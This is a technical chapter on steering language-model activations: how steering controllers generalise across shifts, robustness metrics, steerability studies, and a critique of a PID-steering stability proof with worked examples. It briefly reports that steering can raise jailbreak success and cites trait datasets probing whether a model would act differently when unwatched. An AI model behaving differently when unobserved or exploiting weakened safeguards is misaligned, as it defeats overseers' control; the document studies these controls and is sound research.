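A controlled model *generalises* if it behaves well on inputs unlike the controller's calibration data. Such *out-of-distribution* (OOD) inputs differ from that data in source, topic, format or situation. Inputs from the same source as the calibration data are *in-distribution*.

A test input counts as new if it differs from the controller's calibration data, even if it resembles the much larger body of text used to train the model. For example, a question in Korean may be routine for the model but still count as new if the designer calibrated the controller using only English prompts.

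### Kinds of shift

It means little to say that a controller generalises until someone specifies what changed between the calibration data and the test. At least seven things can change:

| What changes | Calibration data | New input |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | a question in one template | the same question in another template |
| System prompt (the operator's standing instructions) | the default instructions | instructions to play a character |
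| Topic | common misconceptions | sports trivia |
| Language | English | Korean |
| Task | factual questions | school mathematics |
| Conversation length | single questions | the fiftieth turn of a chat |
| Hostility | ordinary requests | a request written to defeat the controller |

Success on one of these shifts doesn't guarantee success on another. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) fitted several steering methods on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common false beliefs. It then tested them on new topics, using two other collections of factual questions, and on new tasks, using a general-knowledge exam and school mathematics. The benefits of the paper's own method carried over to the other factual questions. Some of the older methods improved results on TruthfulQA but worsened general reasoning, which a test on TruthfulQA alone would have missed.

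Steering can also look harmless on ordinary questions while making a model easier to attack. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering raised the success rate of *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get answers the model should refuse to give. Accuracy on two standard knowledge tests usually changed by less than five percentage points.

Hostile input differs from the other six shifts because it has no fixed distribution to sample from. An attacker can read the model's reply and try again, so the failure rate depends partly on how long the attacker keeps trying.

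### Three different claims

Suppose a model without a controller fails on 4% of in-distribution inputs and 10% of out-of-distribution inputs, and adding a controller reduces these rates to 1% and 6%.

| | In-distribution | OOD | Difference | OOD rate ÷ in-distribution rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without control | 4% | 10% | 6 points | 2.5 |
| With control | 1% | 6% | 5 points | 6 |
| Failures removed | 3 points, or 75% | 4 points, or 40% | | |

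One can claim that *control lowers the OOD failure rate*, which here falls from 10% to 6%. This is usually what matters most to the model's users, since 40 fewer answers in every thousand go wrong.

One can also claim that *control narrows the OOD gap*, which is the OOD failure rate minus the in-distribution failure rate. The gap narrows exactly when control removes more percentage points of failure out of distribution than in distribution. Here control removes 4 points out of distribution and 3 in distribution, so the gap falls from 6 points to 5. A narrower gap isn't necessarily an improvement. A controller that raised in-distribution failures from 4% to 9% and left the OOD rate at 10% would shrink the gap from 6 points to 1.

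A third claim is that *the controller's own effect persists after the shift*. In the example, whether it does depends on the scale. The effect grows from 3 to 4 percentage points, but it falls from 75% to 40% as a share of the failures that occur without the controller. The claim may also be about something other than failures, such as whether the controller holds a feature at its target strength. A controller could do that in every language while the model's answers in one of them became unreadable.

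The OOD rate and the gap both fall under control, but the ratio in the last column rises from 2.5 to 6 because control removed a larger share of the in-distribution failures than of the OOD failures. The higher ratio does not harm a user who meets only OOD inputs, but it matters to an engineer who tests the model on calibration-like prompts and uses the result to estimate its failure rate on OOD inputs. That estimate is too low by a factor of 2.5 without control and by a factor of 6 with it.

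Ratios of successes can move in the opposite direction from ratios of failures. *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally-Robust Models* (2022), a study of image classifiers, requires a robust model to keep at least 90% of its in-distribution accuracy after a shift. In the example, the uncontrolled model keeps 93.8% (90/96) and the controlled model 94.9% (94/99). By that measure control slightly improves robustness, but by the failure ratio it makes robustness much worse. Both ratios are computed from the same four accuracies, so a study should report all four.

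The two numbers without control are needed because OOD inputs may be harder for the model even without a controller. If a controlled model fails more often in Korean than in English, the controller may be the cause, or the model may have been worse at Korean without it.

### Effective robustness

Researchers in image classification faced a version of this problem years earlier. Many techniques raised accuracy on unusual photographs, but most of them also raised it on ordinary ones, so it wasn't clear whether the models had become more robust or just more accurate in general.

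Taori, Dave and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two imaginary models in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020). The first model scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted test. The second scores 90% and 76%. The second is more accurate on the shifted test, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first. Taori and colleagues would call the first model more robust.

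To separate robustness from accuracy, they took 78 ordinary classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and plotted each model's accuracy on the shifted test against its accuracy on the standard test. On a log-odds scale the points lay close to a straight line. For one shift, a newly collected copy of the standard test, the fit was almost perfect. The line gives a prediction $\beta(x)$ of the shifted accuracy of an ordinary model whose standard accuracy is $x$. The *effective robustness* of a model $f$ is the amount by which it beats that prediction:

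$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)),$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the standard test and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ accuracy on the shifted one. OOD gains count towards $\rho$ only if they exceed what the in-distribution gains predict.

To apply this to the controller above, we need a trend line. We can assume that the shift multiplies an ordinary model's odds of failure by the same factor at every level of accuracy. The uncontrolled model's odds of failure rise from 4:96 to 10:90, a factor of about 2.67. An ordinary model that failed on 1% of in-distribution inputs would then have OOD odds of $2.67 \times 1/99 \approx 0.027$, or a failure rate of 2.6%. The controlled model fails on 6% of OOD inputs, so its effective robustness is about −3.4 points. Control reduced OOD failures, but by less than we would expect from an ordinary model that had improved equally in distribution.

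Effective robustness can also mislead on its own, because a technique may raise $\rho$ by making a model worse on the standard test. Taori and colleagues therefore add *relative robustness*, $\tau = \mathrm{acc}_2(f') - \mathrm{acc}_2(f)$, where $f'$ is the model with the technique and $f$ is the same model without it. The claim that OOD failures fall means that $\tau$ is positive. In the example, $\tau$ is 4 points.

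The two measures gave opposite results in practice. Models trained to resist tiny malicious changes to an image had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a test using neighbouring video frames. On the same test, relative robustness averaged −8.5 points for models of one standard design. These models lost less accuracy between frames than expected, but they were less accurate both before and after the shift.

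In tests of 204 image models, most techniques designed to improve robustness did not make models more robust to natural shifts. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, and even that didn't always work. Robustness to artificial changes such as added noise at best weakly predicted robustness on photographs collected in a different way. This is a reason to be cautious about language-model tests that create a shift by inserting a sentence into the prompt.

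One of the test sets contains only photographs that one particular network had misclassified. Models less accurate than that network scored close to chance on the set, and scores rose steeply among more accurate models. The same selection effect arises if researchers test a controller on jailbreaks that were collected because they beat the uncontrolled model. The uncontrolled model fails on all of them by construction, so almost any change to it will look like an improvement.

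For language-model controllers, someone would first have to build the trend line, for example by measuring many uncontrolled models, or many strengths of simple fixed steering, on the same pair of tests. They would also have to establish which test is in-distribution. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) notes that the original measure relies on a single in-distribution test set, which is a problem when models have learned from different data. Controllers have the same problem. If one controller is calibrated on forum posts and another on news articles, a test of forum posts is in-distribution for only the first.

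### Fixed steering vectors as a baseline

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) is the reference point for steering. It covers fixed vectors, so its results are the baseline a feedback controller has to beat. The study used two models, Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat, and 40 datasets, each about one trait, such as a liking for power, a religious belief or a tendency to flatter the user. Every question had two possible answers, one of which showed the trait. A typical question asked whether the model would say that it can pursue its goals better when nobody is watching.

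For each dataset they computed a difference-in-means vector $v$ from the activations at the answer token, and added $\lambda v$ at one layer. The multiplier $\lambda$ took seven values, from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5. At each value they measured how strongly the model preferred the answer that showed the trait:

$$m = \mathrm{logit}(y_+) - \mathrm{logit}(y_-),$$

where $y_+$ is the answer with the trait, $y_-$ is the other answer and a *logit* is the model's raw score for a token. *Steerability* is the slope of the straight line that best fits the average of $m$ against $\lambda$. For these seven multipliers it works out as

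$$s = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{\lambda} \lambda\, \bar m(\lambda),$$

where $\bar m(\lambda)$ is the average preference over the test questions. A slope of 2 means that raising the multiplier by 1 adds 2 to the logit difference, which multiplies the odds of the answer with the trait by $e^2$, or about 7.4. A slope of zero means that the vector does nothing on average, and a negative slope means that it works backwards.

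If a sensor measured the model's preference between the two answers, steerability would be the $b$ in the previous section's one-number loop, and a negative slope would make that loop unstable at every positive gain.

Tan and colleagues often found negative slopes, even on in-distribution questions. They measured the slope separately for each question and called a question *anti-steerable* if its slope was negative. In several datasets, almost half of the questions were anti-steerable. Some datasets had two clusters of questions, and the vector moved one the right way and the other the wrong way. The average slope of such a dataset can be mildly positive, so earlier studies that reported only averages would have counted it as a modest success.

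The format of the answers partly explains why some questions are easier to steer than others. The researchers had randomised whether the answer with the trait was labelled A or B, and whether it was "Yes" or "No", so the vector shouldn't have encoded the label. Yet the label often predicted how well a question could be steered. In one dataset the vector worked better when the answer with the trait was B, and in another when it was A. Subtracting a constant can correct a model's general preference for one letter, but it can't correct this effect, because the letter changes how strongly the model responds to the vector. The label accounted for much of the variation between questions in some datasets, but in others most of the variation remained unexplained.

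A few traits could hardly be steered at all. Tan and colleagues repeated the layer search on the worst datasets to check whether they had picked the wrong layer, but the best layer was still the same for almost all of them.

### What happened after a shift

For the OOD tests, Tan and colleagues changed the instructions around the questions by adding a sentence that encouraged the trait or its opposite, such as "You believe you are being watched by humans". They put it either in the system prompt or before the user's question. In two of the four shifts, they computed the vector on ordinary prompts and applied it to prompts with the sentence in the user's message. In the other two, they computed the vector under a system prompt that encouraged either the trait or its opposite, and applied it to prompts where the user's message encouraged the other.

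Datasets that were easy to steer in distribution were mostly easy to steer after the shift. The rank correlation between the slopes in distribution and after the shift was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, where 1 means that the datasets are in the same order. A rank correlation doesn't show whether the effects kept their size, because it would still be 1 if every slope had halved. On average, the slopes were smaller after the shift, particularly for Qwen.

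The traits' steerability was also correlated between the two models, at 0.77 in distribution and 0.59 out of distribution. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability depends more on the dataset than on the model. If that's right, switching to another model won't fix a controller for a trait that is hard to steer.

They measured transfer with *relative steerability*. Let $v_A$ be a vector computed in setting $A$ and $v_B$ one computed in setting $B$. Then

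$$s_{\text{rel}} = \frac{\text{slope of } v_A \text{ in setting } B}{\text{slope of } v_B \text{ in setting } B}.$$

The vectors were first scaled to equal length, because a longer vector would produce a steeper slope just by being longer. A value of 1 means the old vector works as well in the new setting as a vector made for that setting, so recalibration would not help.

That is useful to know, but it doesn't show that either vector works. The following slopes are invented:

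| | Old vector, old setting | Old vector, new setting | New vector, new setting | Relative steerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works, and mostly transfers | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Never worked | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| Worked, then stopped | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Works backwards everywhere | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 |

The only useful vector in the table gets the lowest score. In the third row, the controller has lost 85% of its effect, but the ratio is perfect because a vector made for the new setting does no better. Small denominators also make the ratio erratic. If each slope in the second row has a measurement error of 0.05, the ratio could take almost any value, including a negative one. Tan and colleagues dropped cases where the slope of the vector made for the new setting was below 0.25, reasoning that the ratio would probably be noise. This removes the "never worked"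 and "works backwards" cases, but not the one that worked and then stopped, which can be identified only by looking at the slopes separately.

Relative steerability tended to be higher when the unsteered model already behaved similarly in the two settings. Its correlation with the difference in behaviour was weak, at −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen. If this pattern holds, it is a problem for control, because people want to steer a model mainly when a new situation has changed its behaviour.

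The only shifts in this study were changes to the instructions around the questions, so the results don't cover new topics, tasks or languages. All the steering scores came from multiple-choice questions. Tan and colleagues cite earlier evidence that a model's choices between A and B usually agree with what it writes freely, but they didn't test free writing.

### Why some vectors are unreliable

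Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for properties of the calibration data that predict which traits a vector can steer. The experiments used 36 of the same datasets and the same Llama model. The steering vector is the average of activation differences, one for each question, and Braun examined these differences individually.

Steering vectors worked better when the individual differences pointed in similar directions. Braun measured this agreement by the average cosine of the angle between each difference and the steering vector, which is 1 if all are parallel. Traits with high agreement had larger average effects and fewer anti-steerable questions. In the datasets that were easiest to steer, a typical difference was about twice as long as the average vector. In the hardest, it was more than four times as long, because differences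 in conflicting directions mostly cancelled out in the average.

Steering was also unreliable when the two sets of activations overlapped heavily along the steering vector. Braun measured their separation as the distance between their means divided by their spread. A designer can measure both predictors before building a controller, because they need only the calibration data.

Braun also tested whether better calibration prompts would help, using seven kinds that varied in whether they included instructions, worked examples and a filled-in answer. The cosine between two of the resulting vectors for the same trait ranged from 0.07, which is almost perpendicular, to 0.86. But all seven kinds had similar average effects, and none was clearly the best. Each kind moved between 29% and 43% of the test questions the wrong way, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% for individual datasets.

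For many pairs of prompt types, the average effects across traits had a correlation above 0.8. The correlations across individual questions were much lower, and some were negative. Two vectors with the same average effect can therefore fail on different questions, but they would look interchangeable in a study that compares only averages.

Braun concludes that unreliability comes mainly from how the model represents a trait, and that better training data can't fix it. Some traits may not correspond to a single direction. This is plausible, but the evidence is correlational, as Braun acknowledges, and one result counts against agreement as a general predictor. Calibration prompts with instructions made the individual differences agree more closely, yet the resulting vectors steered no more reliably, though all the test questions used the original format, which may have put the other vectors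 at a disadvantage. Braun didn't run an out-of-distribution test, so it is still unknown whether agreement and separation predict generalisation.

The choice of calibration questions may matter more than the format around them. *Genesis Steering* (2026) compares refusal vectors, each computed from one of seven datasets, on five benchmarks of harmful and harmless requests. On Tülu-3-8B, vectors from three datasets used in the model's training scored between 0.92 and 0.99 for steerability, which is measured on a different scale from Tan's. Vectors from four outside datasets scored between 0.73 and 0.98. The ranges overlap, so an outside dataset can work as well as one from the model's training. The model's familiarity with the examples may not explain the difference, since a vector computed from examples left out of training did about as well as one computed from the examples in the same dataset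 that were included.

### Newer tests

A designer can't retune a controller for every new prompt. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) therefore chose each method's steering strength once, on held-out calibration data, and kept it fixed. They then changed the character the model had to play, the template and the language, and encoded some prompts in Base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. They tested four kinds of fixed steering on six models. A method counted as reliable only if it worked on ordinary prompts, left the model's other abilities intact and kept working under these changes.

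On questions about hallucination, the kind of vector that Tan and colleagues studied raised Llama-2-7b-Chat's score for the target answer from 0.59 to 0.78. The steered score was only 0.67 when the prompt assigned a role, and 0.72 with a different template. If the unsteered score stayed at 0.59 under the role prompt, steering lost more than half of its effect there, but the loss was smaller if the role prompt also lowered the unsteered score. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the steered score didn't fall under either change, but steering had only raised it from 0.46 to 0.52.

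In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compare each steered model with the unsteered model in the same language, which removes the ambiguity. They calibrated 23 methods in English on two Gemma-2 models and tested them in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The methods aimed to make the model bring a given concept into its answers to ordinary requests. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: how clearly it expressed the concept, its relevance to the request and its fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer that expresses the concept perfectly but ignores the request scores zero. *Retention* is the improvement in the overall score in the four new languages, divided by the improvement in English.

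The results for four methods on the smaller model, with two billion parameters, show why one number isn't enough. Each cell gives the English figure followed by the average for the other languages:

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction in the prompt | 0.96 → 1.03 | 0.11 → 0.20 | 0.01 → 0.02 | 1.00 |
| A-PSR: learned direction, strength varies with the activation | 1.31 → 1.34 | 0.48 → 0.58 | 0.07 → 0.05 | 0.92 |
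| Difference-in-means vector | 0.31 → 0.31 | 0.27 → 0.61 | 0.26 → 0.58 | 0.46 |
| FLAS: a trained network computes the correction | 1.06 → 0.47 | 0.67 → 0.57 | 0.15 → 0.28 | 0.43 |

The difference-in-means vector and FLAS have almost the same retention, but for different reasons. In the other languages, FLAS lost more than half of its effect on the concept. The difference-in-means vector kept nearly all of its effect, but it damaged relevance and fluency more than twice as much as in English. Someone who measured only the concept would have concluded that this vector generalises almost perfectly. Of the 13 methods with enough effect in English to compare, 11 damaged relevance more in the other languages and 9 damaged fluency more.

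Yang and colleagues left out methods whose overall improvement in English was below 0.1, for the same reason that Tan and colleagues dropped small slopes. They also chose each method's strength on the same English prompts used to compute the ratio's denominator, which they acknowledge may inflate the English results. The bias is probably small, because they picked one strength per method for all its concepts, and it can't explain a retention of 0.46. Averaging over four languages is a bigger concern, because a method could fail completely in Korean and still have an acceptable average.

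On this model, a written instruction kept its effect across languages better than any of the steering methods. It is therefore a second baseline for a feedback controller, and a harder one to beat than the fixed vector. How far the results apply to the strongest current models is unknown, because even these recent tests used small open models from earlier generations.

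## What does the stability proof for PID steering cover?

Researchers usually choose the strength of a steering vector by trial and error. Nguyen and colleagues wanted a method with a guarantee, so they adapted the PID controller, a standard tool in factories, robots and aircraft. Its proportional term responds to the present error, its integral term to the sum of past errors, and its derivative term to the latest change in the error. PID steering uses these terms to compute one steering vector for each layer. Nguyen and colleagues offer a proof that the resulting loop is input-to-state stable if the proportional gain is close enough to 1 and the other two gains are small enough. The proof concerns the average error over the calibration prompts, so it gives no guarantee for any single input, and one of its steps is wrong.

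### The error equation

The derivation treats layers as time steps. It starts from $N$ pairs of prompts, where one prompt in each pair shows the wanted behaviour and the other the unwanted behaviour. Let $x_i^+(k)$ and $x_i^-(k)$ be their activations at layer $k$. The controller adds a vector $u(k)$ to the unwanted one, so the next layer produces

$$x_i^-(k+1) = f_k\big(x_i^-(k) + u(k)\big).$$

The error of pair $i$ at layer $k$ is $e_i(k) = x_i^+(k) - x_i^-(k)$. Its average over all pairs, $e(k)$, is the difference-in-means vector at that layer. The setpoint is therefore the layer's average activation on the wanted prompts, so it changes from layer to layer.

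If an error is small, passing it through a layer is roughly the same as multiplying it by the layer's Jacobian $A_i(k)$. The next error of pair $i$ is then about $A_i(k)\,(e_i(k) - u(k))$. Averaging over the pairs gives

$$e(k+1) = A(k)\,e(k) - A(k)\,u(k) + w(k),$$

where $A(k)$ is the average Jacobian. The last term collects what the averages miss:

$$w(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big(A_i(k) - A(k)\big)\big(e_i(k) - e(k)\big),$$

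plus the part of each layer's response that the linear approximation leaves out. Nguyen and colleagues call $w$ the disturbance, but it is nothing like an open window or an odd message from a user. It comes entirely from the calibration data, and its main part measures how much the calibration pairs differ from one another.

The controller computes

$$u(k) = K_p\,e(k) + K_i\sum_{j=0}^{k-1} e(j) + K_d\,\big(e(k) - e(k-1)\big),$$

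where $K_p$, $K_i$ and $K_d$ are the proportional, integral and derivative gains.

A correction at one layer changes the activations at every later layer, so the order of the measurements matters. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2024) handles this with a method called Mean-AcT, which estimates the shift for the first layer, runs the model again with that shift applied to estimate the second, and continues to the last layer. PID steering can use the same *sequential* procedure, with three terms instead of one.

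### A worked example

With $K_i = K_d = 0$, each layer's vector is simply a multiple of the difference in means. Nguyen and colleagues therefore read earlier steering methods as proportional controllers, which leave a permanent error. To see how large it is, suppose the error is a single number that starts at 1, with $A = 0.9$, $w = 0.11$ and $K_p = 0.5$ at every layer. Then

$$e(k+1) = 0.9\,(1 - 0.5)\,e(k) + 0.11 = 0.45\,e(k) + 0.11,$$

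which settles where $e = 0.11/0.55 = 0.2$. Without control, the error would settle at 1.1. A proportional gain of 1 would do better and leave 0.11, the amount that each layer adds afresh.

This reading fits Mean-AcT better than methods that compute all the vectors on the unsteered model. In those methods, each vector includes errors that earlier corrections have already removed. Adding such vectors at every layer of the example, again at half strength, would drive the error towards −3.85.

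An integral gain of 0.2 changes the example to

$$e(k+1) = 0.45\,e(k) - 0.18\,s(k) + 0.11, \qquad s(k+1) = s(k) + e(k),$$

where $s$ is the sum of past errors and starts at 0. The table also includes an integral gain of 0.084, the value that the paper's formula gives for the fastest convergence:

| Layer | Proportional only | With $K_i = 0.2$ | With $K_i = 0.084$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
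| 1 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.27 | −0.09 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.21 | −0.30 | −0.03 |
| 8 | 0.20 | −0.14 | −0.06 |
| 10 | 0.20 | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| 13 | 0.20 | 0.05 | −0.03 |
| 17 | 0.20 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 20 | 0.20 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

With $K_i = 0.2$ the permanent error disappears, but the loop needs 17 layers to come within 0.01 of the target and stay there. Gemma2-2B has 26 layers and Llama3-8B has 32, so settling would take more than half the network in either model. From layer 4 to layer 7, the error is larger than the permanent error under proportional control. In a real model, $A$ and $w$ also change at every layer, so the value the integral term has to reach keeps changing.

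The overshoot comes from the accumulated sum $s$. To cancel the disturbance, the integral term must supply a push of $0.11/0.9$, which requires $s$ to settle at $0.11/0.18 \approx 0.61$. By layer 3 the errors add up to 1.74. The sum can fall only if the error goes below zero, so the later errors must total about −1.13. The smaller integral gain overshoots by only 0.06 and takes one layer longer to settle.

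The derivative term is meant to damp the overshoot by reducing the correction while the error is falling fast. In the example, a derivative gain of 0.1 lowers the overshoot only from 0.297 to 0.286, and a gain of 0.5 raises it to 0.300. Nguyen and colleagues prove that a sufficiently small derivative gain never makes the first overshoot larger. Their proof compares the controllers with and without the derivative term at one step, and assumes that both reach that step with the same error and the same accumulated sum. They don't, because the derivative term slows the early corrections, which lets the sum grow larger.

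Their simulations show a clear benefit from the integral and derivative terms. They tracked the average error through a randomly initialised Llama3 model with 150 layers and through the pretrained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. With proportional control alone, the error levelled off above zero. Adding the integral term brought it close to zero after a large overshoot, and adding the derivative term made the overshoot much smaller. The curves show only the part of the error that points in its original direction, so they would not show an error that had become perpendicular to it.

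### What integral action cannot cancel

A correction passes through the layer before it affects the next error, so it can only change that error by a vector in the range of $A(k)$, the set of all vectors that multiplication by $A(k)$ can produce. Nguyen and colleagues split the disturbance into a part inside this range and a part perpendicular to it. Integral action can cancel the first part once $A$ and $w$ have stopped changing, but no choice of gains can affect the perpendicular part.

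For example, suppose each layer multiplies one component of the error by 0.9 and a second by 0. If the disturbance adds 0.11 to the second component at every layer, the error there stays at 0.11 whatever the controller does, but the accumulated sum for that component grows to 2.86 after 26 layers. With $K_i = 0.2$, the controller then adds a correction of about 0.57, which has no effect in the linear model but could do harm in a real model. Engineers call this *windup* and usually prevent it by capping the sum, but the formula for PID steering has no cap.

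If $A(k)$ is invertible, the entire disturbance lies in its range. Cancelling the disturbance may still be impractical, because where the layer multiplies a component by 0.01, the correction must be 100 times as large as the disturbance.

### The condition and the mistake in its proof

The stability result for proportional and integral control rests on the condition

$$q + Mh < 1.$$

Here $M$ is an upper bound on how much any layer's average Jacobian can stretch an error, and $h$ is the size of the integral gain. The number $q$ must be below 1 and is an upper bound, across all layers, on the norm of $A(k)(1-K_p)$, which measures how much an error can be stretched after the proportional correction. In the worked example, $q = 0.45$, $M = 0.9$ and $h = 0.2$, so the left side is 0.63 and the condition holds.

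To prove that the condition is sufficient, Nguyen and colleagues bound the lengths of the error and of the accumulated sum (measured from the value at which it cancels the disturbance). Apart from disturbances, the next error is at most $q$ times the present error plus $Mh$ times the sum, and the next sum is at most the present sum plus the present error. These bounds shrink only if both solutions of

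$$(\lambda - q)(\lambda - 1) - Mh = 0$$

have absolute values below 1. Multiplied out, this is $\lambda^2 - (q+1)\lambda + (q - Mh) = 0$. The paper has $q + Mh$ as the last term, and the sign matters. At $\lambda = 1$ the correct expression equals $-Mh$, which is negative, so one solution is larger than 1 for any integral gain at all. The bounds then grow without limit and prove nothing.

The problem is the method of proof, which bounds lengths, and lengths have no sign. Integral action works only if the accumulated sum pushes against the error, but a bound on lengths must also cover the case where the sum pushes with it.

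The condition is also too weak to guarantee stability in general. With $A = -0.5$, $K_p = 0.5$ and $K_i = 0.2$, $q + Mh = 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.35$, which is below 1 as required, but the error eventually grows by about 7.5% per layer. This can happen because a layer with negative $A$ reverses any correction it receives. The condition does guarantee stability for a single number with a constant positive $A$, so the worked example still holds. Nguyen and colleagues report that, in their experience, layers did not reverse the average error along its initial direction, but the theorem is also supposed to cover the thousands of other directions in an activation.

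The paper's stability interval for Gemma2-2B shows the mistake. With a proportional gain of 1, the interval for the integral gain is −0.1355 to 0.1355. A negative integral gain makes the accumulated error push in the wrong direction, so if $A$ is a constant positive number, every negative value in that interval makes the error grow.

The theorem for the full PID controller starts from a stable proportional–integral loop, so it has the same gap. The treatment of curvature, the part of a layer's response that isn't linear, is also circular. Nguyen and colleagues argue that $w$ can include curvature because curvature stays bounded. To show this, they rely on the loop being stable, but they proved that stability by assuming that $w$ is bounded. One can often repair such an argument when errors are small, but strong steering is likely to make them large.

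PID steering may still work in practice, and the paper's experiments are better evidence for it than the theorem is. The interval for Gemma2-2B implies an $M$ of about 7.4, so even the proportional part of the theory requires $K_p$ to be between 0.86 and 1.14. But the experiments include runs with $K_p = 0$. A high integral gain gave poor results in some of those runs, and adding a small derivative gain restored performance. A network also has only a few dozen layers, so slow growth has little time to matter.

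### The average and the individual input

Even a correct proof would only cover the average error over the calibration pairs. During calibration, PID steering with sequential estimation is a closed loop, because the controller measures the average error at each layer after its earlier corrections and responds to it. After calibration, the model adds the same stored vectors to every input, so the method is open loop on new inputs.

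The error of a single input can be split into the average and the input's own deviation, $e_i(k) = e(k) + d_i(k)$. Subtracting the average equation from the equation for input $i$ gives

$$d_i(k+1) = A_i(k)\,d_i(k) + \big(A_i(k) - A(k)\big)\big(e(k) - u(k)\big) - w(k).$$

The correction $u$ appears here only because inputs may respond to it differently, and its value doesn't depend on $d_i$. If all inputs respond in the same way, then $A_i = A$, and any offset common to all of them cancels. What remains is

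$$d_i(k+1) = A(k)\,d_i(k).$$

This equation contains neither a correction nor a gain. The deviation develops exactly as it would in a model without a controller.

A new prompt has no matched partner, so its error must be measured against the average activation on the wanted prompts, but the algebra is the same. Suppose a new input in the worked example starts with a deviation of 2. By layer 17 the deviation is 0.33, only because each layer shrinks it by a tenth. If a controller with the same gains had measured this input's own error, it would have brought the deviation below 0.03. If $A$ were 1.1, the gains would still satisfy the condition, since $0.55 + 0.22 = 0.77$, and the average error would still settle, but the deviation would grow from 2 to about 10.

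The deviations average to zero on the calibration data by definition. Inputs from a new source can have an average deviation far from zero, and PID steering cannot detect it. So even a repaired version of the theorem would not bound the OOD gap.

Rodríguez and colleagues knew that a constant shift can badly overshoot or undershoot on individual inputs. When used to remove something such as toxicity, their method by default leaves a neuron's activation unchanged if it lies outside the range seen in calibration, because shifting it might have unexpected effects. Nguyen and colleagues closely follow the same experimental setup. If PID steering keeps this rule, the current input affects only whether each neuron's activation is shifted, and an unfamiliar input may get less correction than a familiar one.

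### The toxicity experiment

Nguyen and colleagues tested PID steering on 1,000 random prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that often lead models to write something toxic. A classifier counted the toxic outputs, and the researchers averaged the results over ten runs. To see what steering cost, they measured perplexity on Wikipedia sentences, which is lower when a model predicts ordinary text better, and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects:

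| Model and method | Toxic outputs | Perplexity | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, unsteered | 4.17% ± 0.32 | 13.98 | 53.1% |
| Gemma2-2B, sequential Mean-AcT | 0.68% ± 0.21 | 14.92 ± 0.25 | 51.8% ± 0.55 |
| Gemma2-2B, PID steering | 0.51% ± 0.21 | 15.22 ± 0.24 | 51.3% ± 0.52 |
| Llama3-8B, unsteered | 5.80% | 9.06 | 65.3% |
| Llama3-8B, sequential Mean-AcT | 1.21% ± 0.41 | 9.83 ± 0.21 | 64.2% ± 0.40 |
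| Llama3-8B, PID steering | 0.72% ± 0.49 | 9.56 ± 0.20 | 64.5% ± 0.36 |

Sequential Mean-AcT, the best earlier sequential method, already achieves most of the reduction. On Gemma2-2B it reduced toxicity by 3.49 percentage points, and PID steering reduced it by 0.17 more. If the spreads are standard deviations across the ten runs, the standard error of that difference is about 0.09 points, which suggests an advantage but doesn't establish one. On Llama3-8B the difference is 0.49 points with a standard error of about 0.20, which is somewhat stronger evidence.

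Two language models used as judges classed far more outputs as toxic than the classifier did, but gave the same ranking. With Llama3-8B-Instruct as the judge, toxic outputs from Gemma2-2B fell from 13.4% without steering to 3.2% with Mean-AcT and 2.9% with PID steering. PID steering probably improves on Mean-AcT, but not by much. It also has three gains to choose, and the researchers varied them on this toxicity task. If they picked the best setting from those results, the comparison slightly favours their method.

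PID steering reduced MMLU accuracy modestly, by 1.8 points on Gemma2-2B and 0.8 points on Llama3-8B. Perplexity and accuracy were slightly worse than with Mean-AcT on Gemma2-2B and slightly better on Llama3-8B.

This experiment is not a test of transfer. It reports results for one set of prompts and names no shift between calibration and test, so it gives no OOD gap. (The next section describes a later rerun of PID steering by other researchers.)

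### Closing the loop in music generation

Prokopiou, Vikatos and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, built a version of PID steering that does respond to the present output. They used the Multitrack Music Transformer, which writes music as a sequence of notes, much as a language model writes text. Their first experiment repeated the layer-by-layer method in this model, which has only 12 sublayers. The integral term again removed the remaining average error, but the best integral gain was eight times as high for pitch as for note length, which suggests that gains may need retuning for each attribute.

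Their second controller runs from one generation step to the next and acts at a single layer. A *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network, rewrites the activation as a list of 4,096 feature strengths and keeps only the 128 largest. Steering adds $\lambda v$ to this list, where $v$ is a fixed vector and $\lambda$ is the strength, and again keeps only the 128 largest. If $\lambda$ is too small, the steered features aren't among those 128, so steering has no effect. As $\lambda$ gradually increases, the music stays the same at first and then changes abruptly.

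The controller measures the average strength of 32 features that represent the wanted attribute. It compares this with a setpoint that rises smoothly over 64 steps, and sets $\lambda$ between 0 and 3 from the error, the sum of past errors (capped at 10) and the latest change. The loop is closed because two pieces with different feature strengths receive different corrections.

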